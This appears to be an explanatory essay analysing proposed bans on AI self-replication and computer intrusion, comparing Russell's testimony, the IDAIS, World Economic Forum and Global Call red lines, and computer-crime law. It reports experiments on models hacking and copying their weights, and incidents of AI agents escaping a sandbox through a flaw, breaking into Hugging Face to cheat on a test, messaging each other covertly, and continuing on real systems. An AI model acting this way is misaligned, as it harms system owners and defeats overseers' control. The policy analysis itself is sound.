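# Self-replication and breaking into other computers as unacceptable behaviours for AI systems

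## The proposal and the terms it uses

Some scientists want governments to forbid self-replication and intrusion by any AI system. Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other hardware without authorisation. Intrusion means that it gains access to a computer system without permission from those entitled to give it. In written testimony for a US Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, listed "self-replication and cyberinfiltration of other computer systems" as unacceptable from the point of view of technical AI safety (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He wrote that any system that did either should be removed from the market immediately, possibly with a fine for its provider.

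Four days before the hearing, major AI companies had announced a set of voluntary commitments. Russell pointed out that the companies had listed several forms of unacceptable behaviour but had promised only to "give significant attention" to them. He wanted a rule with a consequence, modelled on ordinary product regulation. The makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants cannot sell a product until they show that it meets stated safety criteria.

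Russell conceded that nobody could yet write the most important rule for AI, one that would pick out exactly the systems that threaten human survival, or the precursors that might lead to them. But a regulator could still name some things that no acceptable system would do. Russell called such requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a system that never copies itself or breaks into other computers can do harm in other ways. His list also excluded from the market any system that defames real people or gives guidance on biological or chemical weapons.

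The testimony didn't specify the size of the fine, but Russell proposed one that September at CogX, a technology festival in London. He said the offending system should be taken off the market immediately and its developer fined 10% of annual revenue (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). Russell told the audience that this "puts the existential risk on the company," with the aim of making companies design systems that stay within the limits.

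David van Weel, a NATO official who also spoke at the festival, agreed with Russell that governments should regulate quickly, but warned that rules based on the AI of the day would be obsolete within two years. Roeland Decorte, the founder of a start-up that works with health data, was more sceptical. He said on the sidelines of the festival that regulators would never have the expertise to know what is inside an algorithm. A ban on a behaviour avoids much of both problems, because a break-in remains recognisable when the technology changes, and an investigator can establish that it happened without knowing why the system did it. But Decorte's objection still applies when a developer has to show in advance that a system will never break into another computer, because someone then has to understand the system.

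### From the Senate to the United Nations

Russell's paper *Make AI safe or make safe AI?* is named after the choice behind the proposal. A developer can train a powerful system and then try to curb its harmful tendencies, or can start with a design that is safe. In the testimony, he described the methods used in 2023 to make systems safe after training as "highly porous". He expected rules against specific behaviours to push developers towards research on predictable and controllable systems, because a company that cannot predict what its product will do cannot promise that it will stay within a limit.

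The idea became international through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Russell started them in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. In an early joint statement, scientists from both sides recommended "clear red lines". Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published the statement under the heading *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. A red line is a limit on AI that applies whatever the purpose or the user's request. Operators would have to immediately terminate any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

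The list of lines came from the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. As FAR.AI, the parent organisation of one of the hosts, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), those present included three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize: Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. The organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* marks Russell, Bengio and Zhang among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries:

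- copying or improving itself without human approval and help
- seeking undue power
- helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks
- deceiving designers or regulators about any of the other four

The signatories asked governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its rules met a common standard. This would put pressure on whole countries, whereas Russell's sanction applied to a single product. Developers would carry the burden of proof, and developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic by the organisers' account, though the signatures did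 not bind any government. Later in 2024, the same group met in Venice and made the burden of proof more specific. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those from Beijing.

In March 2025 nine members of a council on the future of AI, including Russell, contributed to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. The others came from universities in Brazil, Singapore, Hong Kong and Britain, and from organisations such as the Mozilla Foundation and the AI company InstaDeep. Their list has nine lines, with self-replication and breaking into computer systems at the top. The document is more cautious than the testimony. The contributors stressed that they were not calling for any of the lines to become law. They mentioned fines, liability and automatic shutdown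 for violations, but not withdrawal from the market, and they worried that overly punitive measures could hold back innovation. They proposed that regulators use registration, licensing and certification before deployment.

Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. It has the most signatures and the least detail of the four proposals. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The non-profits French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society organised the campaign with CHAI. Their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported signatures from more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, nine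 former heads of state or ministers, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By mid-2026 the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, listed more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

To win such broad support, the organisers kept the call general. They endorse no specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their website mentions self-replication and cyberattack only as examples. In a forum post also titled *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, they explained that they left out the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed otherwise. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about current AI, signed with reservations. He wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the sentence about AI surpassing human abilities. The signatures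 are therefore good evidence that many prominent people want some binding limits, but much weaker evidence that they agree on a ban on self-replication or breaking into other computers.

Readers of the post also questioned the historical precedents. The organisers had cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can agree on prohibitions, and one reader objected that the treaty lacked verification and that the Soviet Union had not complied with it. The organisers replied that they knew this, which was why they had asked for verification and enforcement. A year after the launch, no agreement existed. In September 2026, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI should remain under human control. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA and The Future Society joined, welcomed the leaders' statement and urged governments to open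 negotiations on international thresholds "now".

### Uses and behaviours

The World Economic Forum's contributors divided red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. An unacceptable use is something a person must not do with an AI system. Their example is video surveillance with AI tools, which the European Union's AI Act restricts. An unacceptable behaviour is something an AI system must not do, whether or not a person asked for it. For example, a system acting on a user's behalf must not spy on someone through a webcam, even if that would fulfil a legitimate request.

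The categories differ mainly in who has to act. A limit on uses binds the people who use or deploy a system, and the law enforces it like other rules of human conduct, with penalties afterwards, whereas a limit on behaviours binds the designer, and a regulator can attach conditions to the design before anyone switches the system on. The designer must also plan for users who will try to talk the system out of its limits. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, states that a behavioural limit has to withstand "jailbreaking", the practice of wording requests to get around a system's safeguards.

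The same act can be classed as a use, a behaviour, or both. The Global Call lists posing as a human being as a use, the World Economic Forum lists it as a behaviour, and the OECD article lists it as both. Intrusion can also be both. A person who orders an AI system to break into a bank's computers is using it unacceptably, and the system behaves unacceptably if it obeys. Under Russell's proposal, the developer could not avoid responsibility by blaming the customer who gave the order.

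### Ability, attempt and completed act

A rule against self-replication can forbid the ability, the attempt or the completed act. If it forbids the ability, a system breaks the rule as soon as it can copy itself, even if it never does. If it forbids the attempt, a failed effort also counts. If it forbids only the completed act, a system does not break the rule until a working copy runs somewhere else. The four proposals differ on this point, as the table shows.

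| Proposal | Copying | Intrusion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, July 2023 | Act | Act | Immediate withdrawal, possibly fines |
| IDAIS, March 2024 | Ability | Ability to carry out seriously damaging attacks | Market access that depends on national rules |
| World Economic Forum, March 2025 | Act | Act | Fines, liability, automatic shutdown |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 (examples only) | Ability | Uncontrolled release of systems with the ability | Penalties under national law, after a treaty |

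The Beijing signatories addressed capability when they wrote that no system "should be able to" copy itself or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, but their line on power-seeking concerns actions. The Global Call's example on copying also concerns capability, covering systems "capable of replicating". Its example on cyberattack restricts the developer's decision to release a dangerous system, although the organisers list it under behaviours. Russell, by contrast, wrote about a system that "exhibits unacceptable behavior", and the World Economic Forum's contributors wrote about things that systems must not do.

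None of the four expressly forbids an attempt. Russell's "exhibits" might cover attempts, but he did not say so. The gap matters because a rule that covers only completed acts would, oddly, make a system's removal from sale depend on how well its target was secured. A system that tried to break into a network could stay on sale if the network's defences stopped it.

Researchers' terms "capability" and "propensity" match these distinctions fairly closely. Capability is whether a system can do something if it tries, and propensity is how readily it tries without being told to. A rule on ability requires tests of capability, while a rule on attempts also requires evidence about propensity and about what the system does when a user asks for the behaviour.

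Both wordings have drawbacks. A ban on the ability applies before any harm is done, but it also rules out systems that would never misuse the skill, and these skills are hard to separate from useful ones. Administrators copy software between servers every day, and defenders look for the same security flaws as attackers. A ban on the act allows such work but may come too late, since taking the original off the market does not remove copies from other people's machines. Russell therefore combined a ban on the act with a requirement that the provider show, before deployment, that the system will not do the forbidden thing. As a second safeguard, Russell proposed a termination obligation, under which the provider must have a working mechanism that shuts down the system and every copy of it, and must trigger it on detecting, for instance, self-replication.

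### What a regulator would withdraw

Russell wrote of withdrawing a "system", a word that covers several parts. An AI model is essentially a set of weights, the numbers it learned in training. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described to the Senate had 175 billion weights. To run the model on another machine, someone or something must copy the weights there. A replica is a copy that runs and answers requests on the new machine.

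A language model by itself only produces text. It can act on a computer when developers connect it to a harness, software that carries out the commands in the model's text and returns the results so that the model can decide on the next step. Model and harness together make an agent, a system that works through a task of many steps with little or no human help. Russell's example in 2023 was Auto-GPT, which turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent. A model that is harmless in a chat window may therefore be able to attack a network when its harness has the right tools. For this reason testers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it.

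European law also separates the model from the system around it, a distinction that LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes as "somewhat artificial". The distinction affects how Russell's sanction would work in practice. Suppose one company's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and a dozen other products run on the same weights. Withdrawing that agent is enough if the fault lies in its harness, but if the fault lies in the weights, the other products share it and a regulator would have to act against the model itself. Russell's testimony doesn't specify whether he meant the system or the model.

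Withdrawal is easiest where the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and customers reach the model over the internet, because the developer can then stop the service for everyone. The sanction loses most of its effect with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A regulator can fine the developer and take the official download offline, but people who already have the file can keep running and sharing it. In 2023 Russell told the Senate that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible", and he suggested controlling hardware instead. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and those chips could be designed to run only programs with an authorised signature or a proof of safety. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarised a November 2026 interview in which he said that nobody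 can contain such models after their release, and again proposed a hardware solution, with manufacturers building into the chips a security lock that users cannot remove.

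## What counts as self-replication

Companies that offer AI models run many copies of each one and start more when demand rises. A regulator therefore can't withdraw a system just because copies of it exist, and has to decide which kinds of copying to forbid. The four proposals forbid different kinds, so the same event can break one rule and comply with another.

### The four clauses

*Make AI safe or make safe AI?* gives the fullest statement of Russell's rule, "No attempts at self-replication". He wanted it to cover attempts "successful or otherwise", because an attempt indicates unacceptable intent. This closes a gap in his testimony. Russell expected software to detect simple attempts fairly easily, but thought it would be harder to deal with a system that induces people to copy and export its code and model.

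The Beijing statement rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The full text from IDAIS covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The World Economic Forum text says that systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves" and makes no exception for permission, although its introduction calls the behaviour "unauthorized self-replication". The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives the example of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It credits this to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but its wording is looser than the Beijing statement's because it leaves out human assistance and new systems and covers only significant improvements.

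| Document | What makes copying acceptable | Improved successors | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's paper | Nothing stated | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| IDAIS | Explicit human approval and assistance | Forbidden without approval and assistance, including new systems | Not mentioned |
| World Economic Forum | Nothing in the clause, but "unauthorized" in the introduction | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
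| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Explicit human authorisation | Forbidden without authorisation if a system significantly improves itself | Not mentioned |

The word "assistance" makes the Beijing line stricter than the Global Call's example. A system that could copy itself once a person clicked "yes", with no further help, would cross the Beijing line, but the click would be enough under the Global Call's example. Neither document specifies whether approval must come from the developer, the user or someone else.

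Russell's wording has the opposite problem, since it contains no exception. A blogger objected in *Red Lines* that operators will often want a system to copy itself, and imagined a malfunctioning control system on a Mars base that sends a copy of itself to Earth for study. The objection is fair, and an exception for authorised copies would meet it.

A ban on exact copies alone would be easy to evade, because a system could compress its weights, or train them a little further, before moving them. The Beijing signatories prevented this by including new systems, but that also extends the red line well beyond copying, to any system that could build an equally able successor without human help.

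If a rule bans the ability to self-replicate, a failed attempt is evidence that a system lacks that ability but doesn't prove it, because the next attempt might succeed. A regulator applying the Beijing line would have to find out how close the system came to succeeding.

Under the forum post that launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, one reader complained that the example on copying was too broad. Evolutionary algorithms, programs that search for a solution by copying and varying many candidates, have contained self-replicating entities for years. Another reader answered that those copies stay inside a larger program, unlike software that spreads through the internet. The organisers surely meant software that spreads, but their wording doesn't mention other machines, while Russell's explanation does.

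### A working definition

An AI system replicates itself when, without authorisation, it gets a working copy of its own weights running on other hardware, with a harness and instructions that let the copy act. It attempts self-replication when it takes steps towards this, whether or not the copy ever runs. Weights that the system has compressed or slightly retrained still count as its own. Training a successor from scratch doesn't count as self-replication and belongs under a rule on self-improvement.

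To replicate itself, a system has to copy its weights, its harness and its prompts, which are the written instructions that tell an agent what to do. This list comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment at the research organisation Palisade Research. The risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly lists model weights, application code and the software environment in which they run. The weights take up the most space, about 119 gigabytes for the largest open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested.

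Some agents could spread without moving any weights. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source harness for agents, uses a set of text files to give each agent its identity, memory and habits. The model itself can run on a company's servers. According to the forum post *Personality self-replicators* (2026), such an agent needs to copy only those few files, which is far easier than moving a model. The definition leaves out agents that copy only their files, even though in ordinary speech they would have copied themselves. This is because the company that serves the model can stop every copy by refusing its requests, while nobody has that power over weights running on strangers' machines.

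The boundary between self-replicating personalities and self-replicating models may not last. In the discussion below *Personality self-replicators*, the post's author drew a sharp line between the two but expected them to merge once agents can do the same work with open-weight models. An agent that copies its files and also installs the open-weight model it already runs on fully meets the definition.

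Another candidate for the "self" is the persona, the character that a model plays. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written text, researchers took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to support it. With another model's help, the persona then specified what a successor should preserve. The researchers generated 50 conversations to that specification and used them to train a fresh GPT-4o and a Llama model from Meta. When the new models were given the persona's written prompt, the original did not do reliably better than chance against either one at picking its own answers out of 50 pairs. When the new GPT-4o did not have the prompt, the original picked correctly in 49 of 50 pairs. The prompt seems to account for much of the resemblance, and the researchers had set up the training,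 so this is weak evidence that a persona can move itself to another model.

To count as self-replication, a copy has to run on other hardware, because a second session on the same machine stops when someone switches the machine off. A secret copy on another of the developer's own servers counts. So does a copy on a server the system rents with its operator's money, even though the system hasn't broken into anything.

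Authorisation has to come from both whoever is entitled to run the system and the owner of the destination machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses a different test, defining self-replication as copying "without human supervision". The two tests give different results when a company allows software to add copies overnight while nobody watches, or when a user watches an agent make a copy that the user has no right to make.

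People can also give permission in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, says that agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide on each copy. Each organisation would set a replication policy and register every new agent when it is created. The policy would prohibit replication without registration, and technical controls would block regulated actions by unregistered agents. An investigator could then check whether an agent was registered. Advance permission would satisfy the Global Call's wording, but perhaps not Beijing's, because nobody would assist with the individual copy.

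Finally, the copy has to work. Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful only when the new copy answered requests. In their tests of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, the weights reached the target machine in 27 runs, but a replica answered in only 16, so the other 11 were attempts. These tests measured a capability. Even the successful runs were not self-replication in the sense used here, because the researchers had ordered the copying and controlled the machines.

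Some writers use "replication" to mean more than making a copy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines "autonomous replication" as the ability to make copies, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. A system that makes one working copy and stops has replicated itself but has not shown that it can keep spreading.

### What the definition leaves out

Agents often divide a large task by starting sub-agents. These are usually further sessions of a model that is already running, so no weights move, and the operator has allowed them as part of the task. *Law at the Speed of AI* uses "replicant" for both a copy and a sub-agent with a different function. That makes sense for a register but would be far too broad for a ban. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, agents running on open-weight models broke into a target machine and then started a sub-agent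 to do the copying. The copying counts as replication, but starting the sub-agent does not.

A company that adds servers makes working copies on other hardware, but it has the right to, and ordinary software can do the job. The case is less clear when the company gives the job to an AI agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test in which agents balance the load on a service, and it also lists the danger that an agent ignores resource quotas or instructions not to spread. Copies within the quota are part of the agent's job, but any beyond it are unauthorised and count as self-replication if they are copies of the agent's own model.

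An engineer's backup stores the weights without running them, so it is not self-replication. An agent that secretly sent its weights to outside storage would not have replicated itself either until the copy ran, but it would have completed much of the process, and under Russell's rule a regulator could treat this as an attempt.

When a person steals a model's weights and runs them, the result can be as hard to undo as self-replication, but the system itself has done nothing. Withdrawing the system would punish the developer for poor security, which may be justified, but not by a rule about how AI systems behave.

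An ordinary computer worm spreads by itself, making working copies on other people's hardware without permission, and falls outside the definition only because it is not an AI system. Its author has to build in its methods beforehand, whereas Air and colleagues expect a worm with a capable model inside to find weaknesses in unfamiliar systems and adapt to the defenders' response. Such a worm would also need much more powerful hardware. A conventional worm can be tiny, but their replicas needed specialised processors with enough memory for the model, which few servers on the internet have.

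A prompt can also spread. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated what they called an AI worm, a piece of text that makes language models pass it on. According to Air and colleagues, it moves between applications that look up stored documents and feed them to a model. The text is copied, but each application's model weights stay where they are. Air and colleagues treat this as a different threat from models copying themselves, as does the definition.

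### Hard cases

In the table, "not covered" refers only to the clause on copying. Another red line in the same document may still apply.

| Case | Working definition | Russell's paper | IDAIS | World Economic Forum | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user orders the copy | Depends on the user's rights | Forbidden | Forbidden unless a person also helps | Probably forbidden | Acceptable if the order counts as authorisation |
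| The model persuades a person to make the copy | Self-replication if the person had no right to make it | Forbidden | Acceptable on a literal reading | Probably not covered | Depends on whose authorisation counts |
| An open-weight model downloads itself from a public site | Self-replication | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A closed model installs a different model | Not self-replication | Not covered | Doubtful | Not covered | Not covered |
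| An agent writes a worm that contains no model | Not self-replication | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A user might tell an agent to set up a copy of itself on a rented server. If the agent runs on an open-weight model that the user installed, the user is entitled to do this, much as they could install any other program. If the model is closed, so that only the developer holds the weights, the user has no right to them and cannot authorise the copy. Russell's wording forbids the copy in both cases. The World Economic Forum contributors wanted limits on behaviour to hold even when a system is serving a human request, which also suggests that the request would not make the copy acceptable. Still, a developer could argue that a system does not act "autonomously" when it copies itself on request.

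The Beijing line doesn't cover a model that persuades an employee to smuggle its weights out of the building, because a human has then approved and assisted the copying. The World Economic Forum's clause has a similar weakness, because the employee made the copy. The working definition covers the case because the system caused the copying and the employee had no right to do it, although an investigator would have to prove that the model's words caused the employee to act. A milder version has already happened. According to *Persona self-replication experiment*, some personas spread in 2025 by convincing users to run particular prompts. The weights never left OpenAI, which eventually suppressed the personas by retraining its models, rerouting suspicious conversations and removing GPT-4o from the chat interface.

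The download from a public site comes from tests by Air and colleagues. In most successful runs the agent copied the weights from the machine it started on, but in some it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The researchers had not suggested this. When an open-weight model downloads its own weights to install itself, the outcome is the same as if it had sent them across, and all four clauses apply. A monitor that watches for large files leaving the first machine would miss the download, so this is not one of the simple attempts that Russell expected software to catch.

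Under the Global Call's example, any open-weight model that can operate a server well enough to install itself is "capable of replicating", so both developing and deploying it would be prohibited. Russell took a different approach to open models in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate forum in December 2023. Removal from the market would apply to every copy, so copies would have to register themselves and contain code that lets a regulator shut them down. A model that downloaded itself from the official source would therefore include that code. But Russell also noted that it is "trivially easy" to remove the safeguards from open-source models, and the shutdown code might be just as easy to remove.

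Air and colleagues also tested closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, to install. Their successes show that they can carry out the steps of replication, but they installed a different model. The Beijing wording about "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" hardly applies, because Qwen already existed and was less successful than either model at the same task. It would be harder to deny that this was self-replication if an agent handed its instructions and memory to the substitute, which could then pursue the same goals. Air and colleagues list "model substitution" among the ways in which a rogue system might need less hardware.

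If an agent writes a worm that doesn't contain a model, the worm copies itself but not the agent. The only wording on copying that covers such a worm is the termination obligation in the *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), which applies to a system's copies and any "derived active artefacts" it created. That phrase also covers a substitute model that an agent has installed. Under this obligation, the provider would have to stop a program running on strangers' computers, which it couldn't do by refusing the agent's requests. Russell's and the World Economic Forum's bans on breaking into computers would also apply once the worm broke in, as would Beijing's line on cyberattacks if it caused serious losses.

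## What counts as breaking into another computer system

The bans on intrusion differ as widely as those on copying. Russell would forbid attempts to break in, the World Economic Forum's contributors would forbid unauthorised access, and the Beijing signatories would forbid only the ability to carry out seriously damaging attacks.

### What each clause lets through

Russell's paper, which the blog post *Red Lines* reproduces with comments, contains the rule "No attempts to break into other computer systems". Russell expected the rule to be relatively easy to define, and thought that methods already used against human attackers would detect simple cases. But he warned that if a system invents a new kind of attack or manipulates people to get in, the break-in may be detected only afterwards, if at all. A regulator therefore could not rely on monitoring alone, but this doesn't support the blogger's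 conclusion that nobody can regulate the behaviour, since the police also investigate most burglaries after they happen.

An AI system breaks Russell's rule if it tries to break into another computer system, even if the attempt fails. The rule has no exception for permission, so on a literal reading an AI system may not test a bank's network even when the bank asks it to. The rule also does not cover attacks that need no access, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stops working.

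The World Economic Forum text states that "unauthorized system access by AI systems must not occur". The contributors' reasons were that such access violates property rights, threatens privacy and national security, and undermines human control. Because the clause prohibits only unauthorized access, it permits the bank's test. But it doesn't cover a failed attempt or the flooding attack, since neither gains access.

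The IDAIS statement from Beijing rules out systems that can, on their own, carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A cyberattack need not involve access, so this includes flooding a system with traffic. In other respects the line is much narrower than a ban on unauthorised access. A system that can only attack under a person's direction doesn't cross it, and neither does one that can read a stranger's email but do nothing worse. The signatories gave no figure for "serious". Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, covered in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* in August 2026, began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and a place in a class is not a serious financial loss.

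Because the Beijing line bans an ability, it also rules out useful systems, such as a model that can test a bank's defences on its own.

The Global Call's example concerns the uncontrolled release of dangerous systems. It doesn't cover a model still being tested inside a company, which is a large gap. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure in July 2026, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out during internal testing.

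### The same act when a person does it

Legislators have defined computer intrusion by people since the 1980s. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (official text on govinfo) applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains certain information by doing so. This includes information from any "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine on the internet.

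For years it was not entirely clear what made access unauthorised. The Supreme Court addressed this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had a valid login to a government database and used it for private purposes, although his employer allowed only work use. Six justices found that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, rejecting the Department of Justice's reading of it (Mann, *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*).

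The law professor Orin Kerr set out the Court's test in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (Kerr, 2021). The justices compared access to a gate that is either up (open) or down (closed). Outsiders break the law by entering a computer without any permission, and insiders break it by entering a part of the computer that is closed to them. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* gives the Court's own examples of such parts, which include files, folders and databases. Van Buren was allowed into the part he entered, so his bad reason for entering it did not matter.

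The Court left open whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. Kerr favours a test based on authentication, such as a password check, and wants courts to distinguish real barriers from mere "speed bumps". The question matters for AI agents because many websites' terms of use forbid automated visitors. If ignoring those terms counted as intrusion, a regulator applying Russell's sanction would have to withdraw an agent even if it had only read a recipe on one of these sites.

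Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person does not have to succeed in gaining access. Article 2 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires member countries to criminalise intentional access "without right". Countries may limit the offence to people who got past security measures or had a dishonest intent.

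| Law | What makes access wrongful | Required state of mind | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No authorisation, or entry into a closed area | Intent to gain access | A crime under a separate provision |
| Computer Misuse Act | No consent from a person entitled to control access | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Part of the basic offence |
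| Budapest Convention, Article 2 | No right to the access | Intent, and dishonesty if a country chooses | Countries need not criminalise them |

### Which legal tests fit an AI system

The test of permission works well for AI systems because it depends on what the target's owner has agreed to, which an investigator can ask them about. The tests of knowledge and intent are a poor fit, since they depend on the intruder's state of mind.

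Knowledge is hardest to judge when a model treats a real target as simulated. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) summarises a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During security tests, its model Claude reached the working systems of three real organisations. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, which ran the tests with Anthropic, gave it access. A person who honestly believed those instructions would have a good defence under the UK Act.

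If a red line allowed the same defence, developers could protect themselves by telling every model that its targets are simulated. The owners of the three systems had not agreed to anything, whatever Claude was told. A rule for AI should therefore count these incidents as intrusions, and the regulator should consider the mistake when choosing a remedy. If the instructions were the only cause, correcting the test may be enough. But Miner notes that in one incident Claude eventually recognised that a system was real and did not stop, which suggests a fault in the model as well.

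A model may attack a simulated target while treating it as real. This is not an intrusion, because the testers own the target and have allowed the attack, but it is evidence about the model's propensity to break into real systems.

Intent here should mean only that a system's steps are aimed at gaining access, as when it tries one password after another. Investigators can check this in a log. Requiring dishonest intent would excuse too many break-ins, and dishonesty is much harder to establish. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a security test, because it thought the answers might be on the company's servers. It would be hard to say whether that was dishonest in the legal sense, but the model got into Hugging Face's systems either way.

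As a working definition, an AI system breaks into a computer system when it gains access to it, or to a closed part of it, without permission from those entitled to give it. It attempts to break in when it takes steps aimed at such access, whether or not they succeed. A password check, a sandbox or another real barrier makes an area closed, but a line in a public website's terms of use does not. Permission that the AI system gets by deception doesn't count. If the AI system sets up another program to gain access, that program's access counts as the AI system's own.

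### Who is answerable

All three laws apply to people, and a model is not legally a person. The man who wanted a fitness class did not intend a break-in, and presumably neither did the company that made his assistant, so there may be no one who is criminally liable. Leech and Fraser wrote in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (2026) that the attack involved an undisclosed number of acts that "would be felonies if done by a human".

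Commentators disagreed about how much the models were to blame. Fortune (2026) quoted one who said that the agents in Anthropic's case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". In *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins argued that the word "rogue" lets companies like OpenAI escape blame, since it suggests that software makes its own decisions. In his view, OpenAI's agents had done things that the company didn't expect but hadn't restricted. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, stressed in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026) that no one had specifically authorised the models' actions.

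The accounts from Higgins and IST are compatible, because a company can fail to forbid something without authorising it. OpenAI could not have authorised access to Hugging Face's servers anyway. The agents broke in whether or not OpenAI had restricted them, though this does affect how much blame the company deserves.

Russell's proposal treats intrusion as a product defect, which avoids the need to prove intent. In the paper that *Red Lines* reproduces, he requires the developer to ensure that violations cannot occur, even where no human intended misuse. A regulator can withdraw a defective product without convicting anyone. The World Economic Forum contributors instead spread responsibility across developers, deployers and end users. This is fairer where a deployer has configured a system carelessly, but it lets each party blame the others. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to "a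 misunderstanding" with Irregular, according to Miner. A sensible division would make the developer answerable for how the model behaves, the deployer for the access the model is given, and the user for any order to break in, without letting one party's fault excuse another's.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping and infiltrating

In 2026, journalists used "escape" for quite different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguished breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut judged that by October 2026 AI systems had already broken in and broken out, while full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical but might happen soon.

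Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a computer system by technical means or trickery, as human hackers do. The three laws define this act, and it is the main concern of the red line. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime and malicious software at trillions of dollars a year, but considers it largely manageable.

A system breaks out when it leaves the environment in which its developer meant to confine it. OpenAI's models both broke out and broke in. Miner recounts that the only route out of their sandbox was an internal service for installing software, and that the models exploited a flaw in it. That alone counts as intrusion under the working definition, even though the service belonged to OpenAI, because the models got past a barrier without permission. In Anthropic's case, the network was open by mistake, so Claude broke into other organisations' systems without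 having to break out.

Some misconduct inside a sandbox is not intrusion. For months before the attack, OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on the software service, using it as what Leech and Fraser call an "unsanctioned message board". The agents were allowed to use the service, but not for this purpose, so their position is much like Van Buren's with his database.

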